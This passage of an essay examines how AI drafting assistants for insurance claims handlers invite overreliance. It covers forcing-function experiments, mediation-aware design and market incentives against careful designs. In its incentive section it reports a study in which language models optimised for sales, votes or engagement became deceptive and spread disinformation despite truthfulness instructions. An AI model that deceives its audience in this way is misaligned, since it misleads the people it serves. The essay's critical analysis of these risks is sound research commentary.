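Forcing made almost no difference when good and bad advice were taken together. People chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it, 56 per cent without it and 42 per cent with no AI. The gain on bad advice must therefore have come with a loss on good advice, which works out from the averages at roughly five percentage points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which errors matter more. A handler who is slightly too sceptical of refusals will cost the insurer some money by paying a few claims that she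 shouldn't, while one who accepts a wrong refusal may leave a family to pay for a roof that the insurer should have covered.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, though no more mentally demanding. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A supplier that chose the screen handlers preferred might well choose the one they over-relied on most.

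Later tests have given less consistent results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks in which GPT-4o produced a plan and then a draft based on it. In summer 2025, 214 people each reviewed five plan-and-draft pairs, three of which contained a planted error, in a session of about an hour. One group had to identify the hidden assumptions behind the plan's steps. A second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

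Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to cognitive load. People who examined assumptions overlooked errors least often, and people who answered the "what if" questions did so most often. In direct comparisons, however, the only significant difference was between these two groups, not between either group and people who had no questions. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful. The study is therefore better evidence that the type of question matters than that asking questions is better than asking none.

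In at least one study, with 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on chatbots that manipulate their users. The same paper cites five experiments with 731 people that may help explain why results differ. In these, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. Nobody can check a prediction of violence at a glance, the way they can check a plate of food for rice, so a pause may leave the person with nothing useful to do.

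Insurance claims fall between these cases. The handler can check the draft quickly if the photograph of the ceiling and the clause about gradual leaks appear side by side, but if she has to look for them, even a long pause may change nothing.

### The thousandth file

All of these results come from people who were new to the friction. Buçinca's participants experienced it for 15 minutes, and participants in the studies by Chen and Gero and by Ghosh and colleagues for about an hour. A claims handler would face it every working day for years. The most serious objection to friction in routine work is habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it happens. The cookie researchers had already encountered it in their browser tests.

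Frischmann and Benesch suspect that people put up with CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, partly because they understand the reason for them, and that cookie banners cause more fatigue. But they found no study of how people feel about CAPTCHAs. They suggest that friction may sometimes have to be designed so that people learn its purpose.

Researchers have only started to work out how to test this properly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out which effects to estimate, and how to design experiments, when people use an algorithm repeatedly. It draws on medical research into alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive many warnings start to ignore them. An experiment on the answer-first step would need to compare the same handlers' decisions in the first week and the thirtieth.

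Chen and Gero cite longer studies of friction on smartphones, including one by Haliburton and colleagues that followed people in everyday use and found that delays before opening an app supported more intentional use. This is encouraging, but the aim there was different. The delay works as the designer intended if a person gets tired of it and puts the phone down, whereas a handler who gets tired of a delay still has to deal with the claim.

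*Stop Writing for Me* (2026) offers more hopeful evidence from a tool that helps people write about fictional characters only by asking them questions. Users still did all the writing, but they felt less mental burden and more motivation. People who got the tool early used it to get started, and their burden fell quickly, while those who got it later became more absorbed in the story. After the researchers took the AI away, participants said they tended to remember its questions or ask themselves similar ones. The paper describes this as a lasting habit, but the average answer was 4.87 on a seven-point scale, not far above the midpoint, and it measured self-reports rather than behavior. The result still suggests that friction can teach people useful habits, at least when the questions are worth answering.

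Friction also burdens some users more than others. Buçinca and colleagues used a standard questionnaire to compare people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't, a difference psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient. But only those who enjoyed thinking improved significantly on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. Their share of correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while the other group's rose from 3 to 6. In the psychiatric study, forcing failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. The questionnaire measures motivation, not skill or tiredness, but it's reasonable to expect an exhausted handler to behave more like someone who dislikes effort. A badly designed reading step could also shut out handlers with visual or cognitive disabilities, as a CAPTCHA can.

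### Fewer and better interruptions

The obvious response to habituation is to interrupt people less often and at well-chosen moments. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways of doing this in lending, which is quite similar to claims handling. Under selective abstention, the system withholds its prediction when it is too uncertain, and the loan officer decides alone. Under selective friction, the officer always sees the prediction, but uncertain ones carry a yellow flag.

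They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the system puts the probability of one outcome at *p*, the entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The entropy is 0 when the system is certain either way and 1 when *p* is one half. The lender picks a threshold and intervenes on every prediction whose entropy is at or above it. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, every prediction with a probability between about 0.32 and 0.68 triggers the intervention. If the claims assistant puts the probability that a claim is invalid at 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 and the handler gets a flag. If it puts the probability at 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 and she gets no flag.

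Sargeant and colleagues worry about whose applications end up above the threshold. Uncertainty is often highest for groups under-represented in the training data, so a formally neutral rule can send their applications disproportionately into a slower and more variable process. Sargeant and colleagues think both approaches risk unlawful discrimination in Britain, but they consider flags legally safer because every applicant's file still gets the benefit of the prediction. They don't claim that flags lead to better decisions. Flags are meant to make handlers think, but a handler can still approve a flagged draft at once. Buçinca's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that flags help. Participants who saw a confidence figure on uncertain suggestions did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

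The answer-first step combines the two approaches by withholding the draft for a while and then showing it. The supplier could save time by requiring it only when the assistant is uncertain about a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler receives 15 drafted refusals a day, three of them wrong, and that the step adds four minutes to each, or an hour a day. If Buçinca's figures carried over to insurance, which is a generous assumption, she would accept 48 per cent of the wrong refusals instead of 64 per cent. She would catch about one more wrong refusal every two days, with roughly two hours of extra work for each. Now suppose the assistant is uncertain about five of the 15, including two of the three wrong ones. The step would then take 20 minutes a day, and each extra catch would take about an hour.

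The third wrong refusal would go out as before, and it may matter most, because the rule depends on how well the assistant estimates its own uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues note that models can be accurate on average but badly calibrated for particular groups, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often they are right. An assistant trained mostly on modern brick houses might be 95 per cent sure about a claim for a thatched cottage and still be wrong. The supplier would do better to also apply the step to a random sample of confident refusals and to any claim that looks unlike the training data, whatever probability the assistant gives.

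The experiments also suggest what the handler should do during those four minutes. The screen should show the evidence beside the question, so that checking is easier than starting again. The question should concern the draft's assumptions, such as whether the photographs support the claim that the leak began before the storm. Because User Echo's users could adopt the finished text, the handler should write the deciding sentence of the refusal letter herself and take the rest from the draft. This would add to the four minutes, but it would keep her involved at the point where an error would reach the claimant.

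These results fall well short of the invented target in the fairness table, that handlers catch eight in ten wrongful refusals. Even with forcing, Buçinca's participants chose the right ingredient in only 27 per cent of the cases where the AI misled them. Experienced handlers with a proper file might do much better than online participants judging pictures of food. Regular planted-error tests would show whether they do, and would also reveal any habituation.

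A second warning sign would be a handler whose provisional decision is almost always "refuse". Like someone padding a prompt with repeated letters, she is completing the step without the thought it was meant to require, probably because her daily target did not change when the insurer added the step. An insurer that does this without allowing more time would get little extra scrutiny. But its record of provisional decisions would make each refusal look as if a person had reached it independently, and a claimant who appealed would have to argue against that record.

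## Mediation-aware design: anticipating how a product changes its users

The answer-first step changes what a handler does with one file. Over several years, the assistant may also change what she notices in a damaged house and what she considers a fair decision. These are examples of technological mediation, the way a technology shapes what its users perceive, do and come to value. Mediation-aware designers try to foresee these changes while they can still alter the product.

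### The scan and the parents

In *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek uses ultrasound scans in pregnancy as an example. When he wrote, Dutch couples could have two routine scans. The first, at ten to twelve weeks, determined the fetus's age and measured the fold at the back of its neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at twenty weeks, looked for defects early enough that abortion was still legal under certain conditions.

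Verbeek thinks a fetal scan changes how parents and doctors see the fetus, as well as making it visible. An eleven-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby. It seems to float alone, with no sign of the mother's body. Once parents can see its sex, they can call it by its name, and they often put a print in the baby album. All this leads them to see the fetus as a person. The scan also makes the fetus a possible patient, whom doctors describe in measurements and risks.

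The parents' decisions change too. Once scans are routine, refusing one becomes a choice, and other people may think it irresponsible. Even a couple who only want to know the due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face for signs of a problem. The neck measurement gives only a probability, and certainty requires an amniocentesis, which Verbeek says causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. The scan influences people in different directions, since it can also strengthen the parents' attachment, and opponents of abortion use the images in their campaigns.

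His evidence is uneven. He cites a newspaper report for the claim that the twenty-week scan led to more abortions for less severe defects, such as a harelip. But his main point, that many couples who wanted a look at their baby ended up with a decision they had never asked for, doesn't depend on that claim.

### Ethics by other means

Verbeek (2006) argues in *Materializing Morality* that designers are doing "ethics by other means" whether or not they intend to, because ethics is about how to act and products influence how people act. A supplier that puts the approve button under the draft has taken a position on how much attention a refused claimant deserves, even if its engineers were only trying to save space.

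Verbeek combines two older ideas. Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour use the word "script" for the behaviour a product steers people towards. A plastic coffee cup, for example, steers people towards throwing it away, because it would not survive much washing. Don Ihde, who founded Verbeek's school of philosophy, observed that instruments amplify some aspects of the world and reduce others. An infrared camera shows whether a tree is healthy but loses most of what the naked eye would see. Affordances concern what a user can easily do, so they cover scripts quite well, but mediation also covers what she thinks she is looking at.

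Verbeek proposes two methods for anticipating how a product will affect its users. One is mediation analysis, in which the designer tries to imagine those effects in advance. His example is Eternally Yours, a Dutch designers' collective concerned that people throw most products away long before they wear out. Its designs included a couch with a pattern stitched into the velour that gradually appears with use, and a heater with ceramic shells that the owner has to arrange around the heating element. The designers hoped that owners would grow attached to these objects and keep them, though Verbeek gives no figures on whether they did.

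The other method builds on constructive technology assessment, in which users, pressure groups, companies and designers meet while a product is under development and try to agree on its design. Verbeek thinks such meetings pay too little attention to how the product itself will affect people. He would therefore add those effects to the agenda and give participants the vocabulary of mediation to discuss them. His method differs from value sensitive design mainly in emphasis, because participants discuss how the product might change what they value as well as what they value now.

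### Where a product acts, and how strongly

Verbeek's *Technology design as experimental ethics* (2013) later turned the analysis into a kind of checklist. Its first column, adapted from Steven Dorrestijn's work, covers where a product acts on people. A turnstile acts physically, a smart energy meter acts cognitively by giving information, and a reliable train service acts contextually by shaping the setting in which people decide how to get to work.

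The second column comes from *Design for Socially Responsible Behavior* (Tromp, Hekkert and Verbeek, 2011), which sorts influences by how strong and how noticeable they are.

| | Noticeable | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Coercive: a speed bump | Decisive: a tall building without a lift, so that people take the stairs |
| Weak | Persuasive: a beep that reminds drivers to wear a seat belt | Seductive: a coffee machine in the hall, which leads colleagues to chat |

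The last column separates effects on individuals' experiences and actions from effects on society's shared practices and ways of interpreting things. All 48 combinations are possible, so the checklist is poorly suited to being filled in like a form. Verbeek describes it as an aid to an "educated guess".

The right kind of influence depends on why people behave as they do. Tromp and colleagues compare two remedies for fare dodging. A ticket gate should work on passengers who forget to buy a ticket, but perhaps not on those who have no money or enjoy the risk. A ticket that doubles as a lottery ticket might tempt all of them. These predictions are conjectures, but the same reasoning applies to insurance. A reminder to read the file would help a claims handler who forgets to, but not one who has no time.

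### The claims assistant, feature by feature

Verbeek's worked example is a remote-care system for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, who have to exercise enough to slow the disease without overdoing it. Sensors track their activity and condition, and a web portal advises them. Verbeek expects that patients may start to see their whole lives in medical terms and will bear more of the responsibility when something goes wrong. Nurses may spend less time talking to patients and more time making the system work.

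The same exercise for the insurers' original assistant gives the table below. The last column is guesswork, as it would be for any designer.

| Feature | Where and how it acts | What it may change over the years |
|---|---|---|
| The draft appears before the file | Cognitive, persuasive | Handlers search the photographs for support for the draft, and an unusual house starts to look suspicious |
| The approve button is under the draft and the file is in another window | Physical, seductive | Reading a whole file feels like an exception that needs an excuse |
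| The insurer sets staffing by the speed of approval | Contextual, decisive | New handlers never learn to judge a claim without a draft |
| No letter goes out until a handler approves it | Physical, coercive | Handlers answer for decisions they barely made |
| Every refusal comes with fluent reasons | Cognitive, seductive | Managers and claimants assume that a well-written refusal is a considered one |

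The fourth row is the easiest to overlook, because human approval looks like a pure safeguard. It makes handlers responsible for a decision they didn't ask to make, a little like the parents, but without giving them the real choice the parents gained.

Verbeek then asks designers to assess the effects they have found, starting with the ones they intend. The intended effect here is fairly good, since a family with a hole in its roof gets its money sooner, though much of the time saved comes from handlers reading less. Designers next assess the unintended effects, for which he thinks they are partly responsible if they could have foreseen them. A supplier that sells an assistant as a way to handle more claims with fewer people could have foreseen that handlers would lose the skill of judging claims.

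The form of the influence matters as well. Verbeek thinks many people would be less troubled by a road layout that quietly slows drivers down than by a shop that uses smells to make customers buy more than they meant to. By this standard, the approval lock is the least worrying feature in the table because everyone can see it. The staffing level is the most worrying because nobody forbids a handler to read the file, so when she skims it she may well blame herself rather than the staffing.

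Finally, designers look at outcomes, which can differ a lot from what they planned. Speed bumps slow cars, but they also attract skateboarders. So insurers whose claims handlers use an AI assistant would need to check from time to time how well the handlers decide claims with it switched off.

For the lung patients, Verbeek suggests limiting checks of their condition to two a day and requiring regular visits to a nurse or doctor. The insurers could similarly send handlers some claims with no draft, so that they keep practising their own judgement, and have them telephone the claimant before refusing a claim. Neither idea appears in the value sensitive study's fairness table, whose requirements concern how well the screen serves the current claim rather than how several years of using it will change the handler.

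### When the values change too

Listing values at the outset is also limited because the values may change. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied how people worked out new meanings of privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera. The study responds to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change but hard to predict while it is new, and hard to change by the time its effects are clear. Watching people argue about a new product gives designers some evidence between these two stages. Kudina and Verbeek call this a modest form of anticipation, which seems right, since people who post about a new gadget are not representative of society.

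Fairness in insurance could shift in the same way. In the assistant's first year, a claimant who says she wants fair treatment probably means that she wants someone to read her file. Five years later, she may mean that she wants the same result as her neighbour. If the supplier repeated its survey of values then, it would find that the assistant had become fairer, even though nobody had improved it.

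This makes it hard to say whether things have got better or worse. The claimant may have learned something, for example that human readers used to favour people who wrote well, or she may only have got used to the service. Following Michel Foucault, Verbeek argues that people can criticise a technology only from within a life it has already shaped, so they keep some critical distance but should not overestimate it. I think this description is true, but it gives a designer no way to tell learning from resignation. Designers could partly remedy this by keeping the original norms on record, so that changing one requires an explicit decision, and by asking some people who have never dealt with the assistant for their view.

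Verbeek concludes that ethicists should accompany a technology through design, introduction and use, rather than act as border guards who approve or reject it once it is finished. He later developed this idea with Daniël Tijink into the guidance ethics approach, in which people who deal with a particular technology discuss its effects and the values at stake, then propose changes to the product, its surroundings and the way people use it. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend monitoring whether a system meets its values, and accompaniment also involves monitoring the values themselves.

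### The designer fallacy

All of this assumes that designers can predict a good deal, which Ihde (2008) gives reasons to doubt in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*. He compares the idea that "a designer can design into a technology, its purposes and uses" (quoted in McCormack, Wilson and colleagues, 2024, *Mimetic Poet*) to the belief, which most literary critics have given up, that a text means whatever its author intended. Verbeek's own examples support Ihde. Inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter as aids for people who could not hear or see well. Even a product that people use as intended can have unplanned effects. Revolving doors, for example, kept out draughts but also people in wheelchairs.

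The answer-first step could easily have the same problem. A manager who found its record of provisional decisions might count how often each handler disagreed with the assistant and treat the disagreements as mistakes. Handlers would soon learn to guess the assistant's draft. A step meant to protect their independent judgement would then train them to give it up, even though the supplier had not changed the software.

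Verbeek largely accepts Ihde's point. He says that a product's effects come from its users and the product itself as well as its designer, and that no method will predict them all. The fallacy is a reason not to be sure, but a designer can still make useful guesses. For example, one who had thought about the scorecard beforehand could have kept individual records away from managers. But the couch, heater and lung-disease examples don't compare an analysis made in advance with what later happened, so it is unclear how often such guesses are right.

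Trying a product out is still the better test where possible. McCormack and colleagues, who had Ihde's warning in mind, built a device on which people compose short poems from magnetic words and a language model replies. The first version had four markers for choosing the kind of reply. Early testers liked the control, but they found the replies wordy or cryptic and the four modes hard to tell apart, so the team changed how it prompted the model. Such testing finds confusing markers quickly, but it won't find a change in what handlers think their job is, because that takes years.

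### Who may steer?

In 1995 the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis argued that people should stop moralising at each other about taking short showers and paying fares, and leave some of this work to devices such as water-saving showerheads and turnstiles. His critics replied that steering people through their surroundings takes away their freedom, and with it the moral worth of what they do. They also thought it would replace democratic politics with rule by engineers.

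Verbeek answers that laws restrict freedom too, and few people think the ban on murder offends human dignity. He adds that products influence people in any case. Wide roads and powerful cars encourage drivers to speed, so drivers are influenced even in a country that refuses speed limiters. If nobody discusses these influences, designers decide alone how products will influence people, as the critics feared.

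Designers cannot avoid influencing people, but that doesn't make any particular influence acceptable. A manager can't avoid influencing her staff either, but she can still do it by manipulating them. The comparison with law is also weak in one respect, as Verbeek admits, because laws are made democratically and screens are not. His remedy, the meeting of stakeholders, is better than leaving the matter to engineers, but the stakeholders are not elected and the insurer can ignore what they decide.

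Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue instead that designers may nudge people as long as those people can opt out. For example, a canteen may put the salads within easy reach if it still sells croquettes. Verbeek objects that this treats people as if they stood outside the technologies around them and could simply accept or reject them. He would rather users understood how products affect them and worked out their own way of living with those products.

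The insurance case raises a simpler difficulty, which is that the claimant bears the consequences if a handler opts out of the answer-first step. Canteen nudges steer people for their own good, so the right to refuse them matters a great deal. A speed bump outside a school mostly protects people other than the driver, and hardly anyone thinks drivers should be able to switch it off. The answer-first step is closer to the speed bump, which makes it easier to justify than a chatbot that withholds answers because its maker thinks users ought to practise their writing. It still matters whether handlers know what the step is for and whether claimants had any say in it.

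### Is power missing from the picture?

Critics have long complained that postphenomenology, the school of Ihde and Verbeek, studies one person with one device and neglects the structures around them. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) lists several of these critics, including David Kaplan, who thinks the school risks being "naïve to power" if it ignores political economy, and Andrew Feenberg, who wants it to study groups of people instead of a single user. This criticism is serious for an approach meant to remedy structural risk.

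According to Longo and Kudina, Verbeek has replied in two ways. Drawing on Foucault, he treats power as part of mediation itself, not as a force that acts on it from outside. In his "political postphenomenology," he also traces how private experiences become shared practices and public debate, drawing on Hannah Arendt's view that politics happens where people appear before one another and judge a common world.

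Longo and Kudina extend the second reply to AI. They study people who ask ChatGPT to describe them based on past conversations. One blogger wrote that the result "sounded like me without being about me". On Reddit, where people compared their descriptions, one joked that his fitted "basically everyone on Reddit". These private exchanges became a public discussion of what makes a good description of a person. Longo and Kudina conclude that people can make political sense of a system without seeing its code, as drivers do when they learn to game a ride-hailing firm's surge prices. They recommend interfaces that help people revise and contest a system's descriptions of them, and they want policymakers to look beyond transparency to how AI makes people visible to others.

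This would be useful to claimants. Someone who receives a well-argued refusal has no reason to doubt that a person thought about it. If twenty claimants compare their letters and find the same paragraph in all of them, they have reason to doubt it and could start to campaign together. The evidence for the wider argument is thin, though. It consists of some blog posts and press articles, a few scholarly accounts and a Reddit thread, all chosen as illustrations.

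The reply also answers only half of the complaint. It shows quite well that using a product is never a purely private matter, but it doesn't explain why five insurers cut their staff within months of each other, or who could make them stop. Handlers might understand exactly how their targets have changed them and still have to meet those targets. By the one-agent test, their understanding leaves most of the risk in place.

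Constructive technology assessment does at least account for these pressures. It describes technology as a kind of evolution, in which designers produce variations and the market and government regulation, among other things, determine which survive. It advises designers to anticipate that selection, partly to avoid wasting effort on products that consumers or regulators will reject. A supplier that followed this advice in the insurers' market would probably drop both the claims without drafts and the telephone calls before any handler had tried them.

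## The incentive objection: competition chooses the designs

Supporters of the incentive objection think most protective designs would lose out, as the claims without drafts did. Managers and customers mostly choose designs that cut costs or increase use, so better design methods would improve the proposals without changing which ones they choose.

### How a careful screen loses

Suppose the supplier does build the answer-first step and tries it on half of one insurer's handlers for a month. Its dashboard shows the minutes spent on each claim, the claims closed by each handler and the handlers' ratings of the software. The new screen takes longer, so it does worse on the first two measures. It probably does worse on the ratings too, since Buçinca's participants found such designs more complex. It leads to fewer wrongful refusals, but the dashboard doesn't show these. In the insurer's records,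 a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal unless the claimant appeals and wins. The supplier follows the data in good faith and keeps the old screen.

A supplier that kept the careful screen anyway would have to sell it to insurers who compare handling times. This pressure doesn't depend on greed, because a manager who worries about claimants sees the same dashboard as one who doesn't.

Software can now do some of this selecting itself. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent rise in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in social media engagement (such as clicks and replies) with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit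 instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, and a large percentage rise can start from a small base, so the figures don't predict what a real company would see. But they show that optimising for success with an audience can produce deception that nobody requested.

Something similar seems to have happened more slowly on real platforms. The main example in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, 2024) is Amazon's product search, which first helped customers find good, cheap products. Amazon later gave more of the top places to paid advertisements, and people went on clicking the top results out of habit. O'Reilly's research team found that the sponsored products people clicked most were on average 17 per cent more expensive and ranked 33 per cent lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. On this account, the trouble with search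 and social media algorithms was never an engineering problem, because the companies' engineers had already built helpful rankings.

Amazon disputes this. A spokesperson said the research overstated what its limited data could show, and that Amazon labels its advertisements and mixes them with unpaid results chosen for relevance, price and delivery speed. The research does not establish how much customers lost overall, but it still fits the objection fairly well, because Amazon changed a design that served users once a different design was more profitable.

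### Two minutes per claim

Invented numbers can illustrate the insurer's decision. Suppose the answer-first step adds two minutes to the average claim and a handler costs $30 an hour. Each claim then costs $1 more to process, or $1 million a year for an insurer that handles a million claims a year. If the step also prevents a wrongful refusal on 1 per cent of claims, and each of those claims is worth $500, claimants gain $5 million a year.

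Someone who counted the claimants' money as well as the insurer's would adopt the step. The insurer, if it considers only its own accounts, counts the part of the $5 million that would otherwise come back to it through complaints, lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It adopts the step unprompted only if that part exceeds $1 million, which means that it must bear over 20 per cent of the loss. In general, the share *s* that the firm bears must satisfy

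*s* > *c* / (*p* × *L*),

where *c* is the extra cost per claim, *p* is the proportion of claims on which the design prevents a wrongful refusal, and *L* is the loss from each one.

Under this formula, designers have more of a role than the objection suggests. If the supplier finds a way to catch the same errors in one minute instead of two, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and some insurers that rejected the first version might accept the second. If handlers click through the first version and it prevents only a fifth as many errors, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, so an insurer would have to bear the whole loss for the step to pay for itself.

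But the 20 per cent figure is also too low for an insurer that pays claims with its own money, because it leaves out the cost of the claims. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $500 claim keeps the $500. If the step works, the insurer pays out $5 million more, on top of the $1 million in wages. It therefore saves money only if wrongful refusals would otherwise cost it more than $6 million, or 120 per cent of what the claimants lose. The 20 per cent figure fits a company that pays claims with somebody else's money, such as an employer's.

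Appeals do little to close this gap. If each successful appeal costs an ordinary insurer the $500 it already owed plus $200 in staff time, careless refusals would remain cheaper until about 8,600 of the 10,000 wrongly refused claimants had appealed and won. This matters as long as the insurer looks harder for mistakes that cost it money than for mistakes that save it money, even if it doesn't want wrongful refusals.

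The same numbers give less support to the other half of the objection, that a careful firm will lose customers to its rivals. If the insurer has ten million policies, $6 million is 60 cents per policy, and hardly anyone would change insurer over 60 cents a year. A firm that adopted fifty such protections could lose customers, because its premiums would be $30 higher and a price comparison site would show it. So could a firm that kept a full staff of readers while its rivals cut theirs. For a single cheap change to a screen, the more likely obstacle is that nobody at the insurer has a reason to approve it.

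### Why so little of the harm comes back

Economists call it a market failure when a producer doesn't bear the full cost of its product to society. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to general-purpose AI, where it finds that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Wrongful refusals have all three features. They fall on thousands of separate households, the damage from an unrepaired roof may not appear until the next winter, and a claimant who suspects a mistake can't easily tell whether to blame the draft, the handler or the staffing.

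Liability law could return some of the cost to the firm, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law is suitable. Responsibility is split among a model's developers, the companies that build products on it, the organisations that deploy those products and the people who use them. The public does not have full information about how each company managed the risk. In the claims case, the supplier can point to its warning that some drafts will be wrong, and the insurer can point to the handler who clicked "approve".

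*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the conditions for the market to work. Customers would need accurate information about how safe each product is, and they would have to use it, by paying less for unsafe products or not buying them. The claimant is the insurer's customer, so in principle she can do this. But she buys her policy before she knows whether she will ever claim, and if the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, she may not know it.

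People who buy nothing have even less influence. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. A neighbour whose ceiling gets wet because the flat above stays unrepaired is in a similar position, because she never chose the insurer and can't leave it.

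Some AI developers accept that this limits what they can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. Its definition of structural risks is close to the one-agent test, but it also covers changes to a single system's goals or safety controls. The paper leaves such risks out of its plan and describes them as much harder for a developer to address, because they often need "new norms or institutions to shape powerful dynamics in the world".

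Shah and colleagues left structural risks outside their paper's scope, which doesn't show that design fails. A company may also find it convenient to leave these risks to others. Still, they propose technical remedies for most of the dangers they cover, so the lack of one here is notable.

### When rivals race

So far the insurer has been weighing its own costs, but Askell and colleagues explain how rivals can push it further. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, it becomes more likely to lead and its rivals become less likely to, so they have a reason to make the same cut. Once they all have, each has roughly the same chance of leading as before, but all their products are riskier. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would do better if no one made the cut, but each expects to gain by making it.

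Price wars have the same structure and mostly benefit customers. In the insurers' case, competition both harms and helps customers, because the staff cuts that leave files unread also lower everyone's premiums. Customers see the lower premium every year, but only a few find out that their file went unread, for example after a roof leak.

Askell and colleagues call this a pessimistic scenario. It assumes a real advantage in being first, though companies that enter a market later can often learn from the leader's mistakes and do better. But the 272 experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also take the danger seriously. They rated 24 AI risks over the next five years, and competitive dynamics, in which companies or states rush out unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. With no new safeguards,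 the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

These figures summarise beliefs and don't measure how often such things happen. When the experts in the same survey imagined practical safeguards, they no longer gave competitive dynamics more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, although they still did so for dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. They seem to have thought that people can restrain racing.

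### An experiment with two racing companies

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to represent a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Players also earned a small payment each round, in units worth two pence.

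| Your choice | Payment if rival plays Safe | Payment if rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe.

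The prize makes it hard to stay safe. In a race of nine rounds, the average under the rules, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one plays Unsafe once, she wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, her chance of a setback is only one in ten, so she can expect about 99 units, while her rival gets less than nine. A player who suspects that her rival has worked this out has good reason to play Unsafe first.

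Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that each person's taste for gambling would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as the first model predicted.

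The study's main conclusions come from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with roughly double the odds in the most detailed model, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance in the preregistered model.

The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker still. Among players who had just played Safe, being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices, but the association was statistically significant in only one of the two detailed models. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers warn against reading these associations as causal.

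The game differs from the insurers' situation in larger ways. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have chosen without one. Players who took the risk also bore all of it, whereas an insurer's careless refusals harm its claimants. The players were online volunteers competing for a £2 prize, not managers answerable to a board. The experiment does suggest that many people will risk their winnings when a rival might otherwise get ahead. It is reasonable to worry that they would do so more readily if someone else bore the loss, but the experiment didn't test that.

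### Would customers pay for a careful insurer?

One reply to the objection is that customers will pay for reliability. An insurer known for reading its files could charge a little more, and over many years a good reputation might be worth more than faster handling. Askell and colleagues think companies that plan far enough ahead have an incentive to be reliable, provided customers can find out which companies are careful.

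*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) suggests how much that condition matters. It simulated a market in which AI agents choose among competing recommendation platforms on their users' behalf, and a third of the platforms exaggerated what they offered. These platforms got the agents' top attention 73 to 78 per cent of the time when the agents had no record of past results, and 36 to 41 per cent when the agents could check how earlier claims had turned out. The result held with four different models as evaluators.

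The same market thus rewarded exaggeration or reliability depending on whether anyone recorded outcomes. This is good news for designers, because they can build such a record. But even with the record, the exaggerators got slightly more than their share. And while the simulation recorded whether a recommendation had turned out well, nobody keeps such a record for refused claims. To create one, somebody would have to re-examine a sample of refusals from all five insurers, and the insurer with the worst results would have little reason to cooperate.

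The insurers are also the assistant's customers, and they would pay for some kinds of reliability. A version that caught exaggerated claims would sell well, because each one it caught would save the insurer money. The supplier could earn a reputation for accuracy while the assistant's refusals stayed as careless as before.

### Does a market leader have room to be careful?

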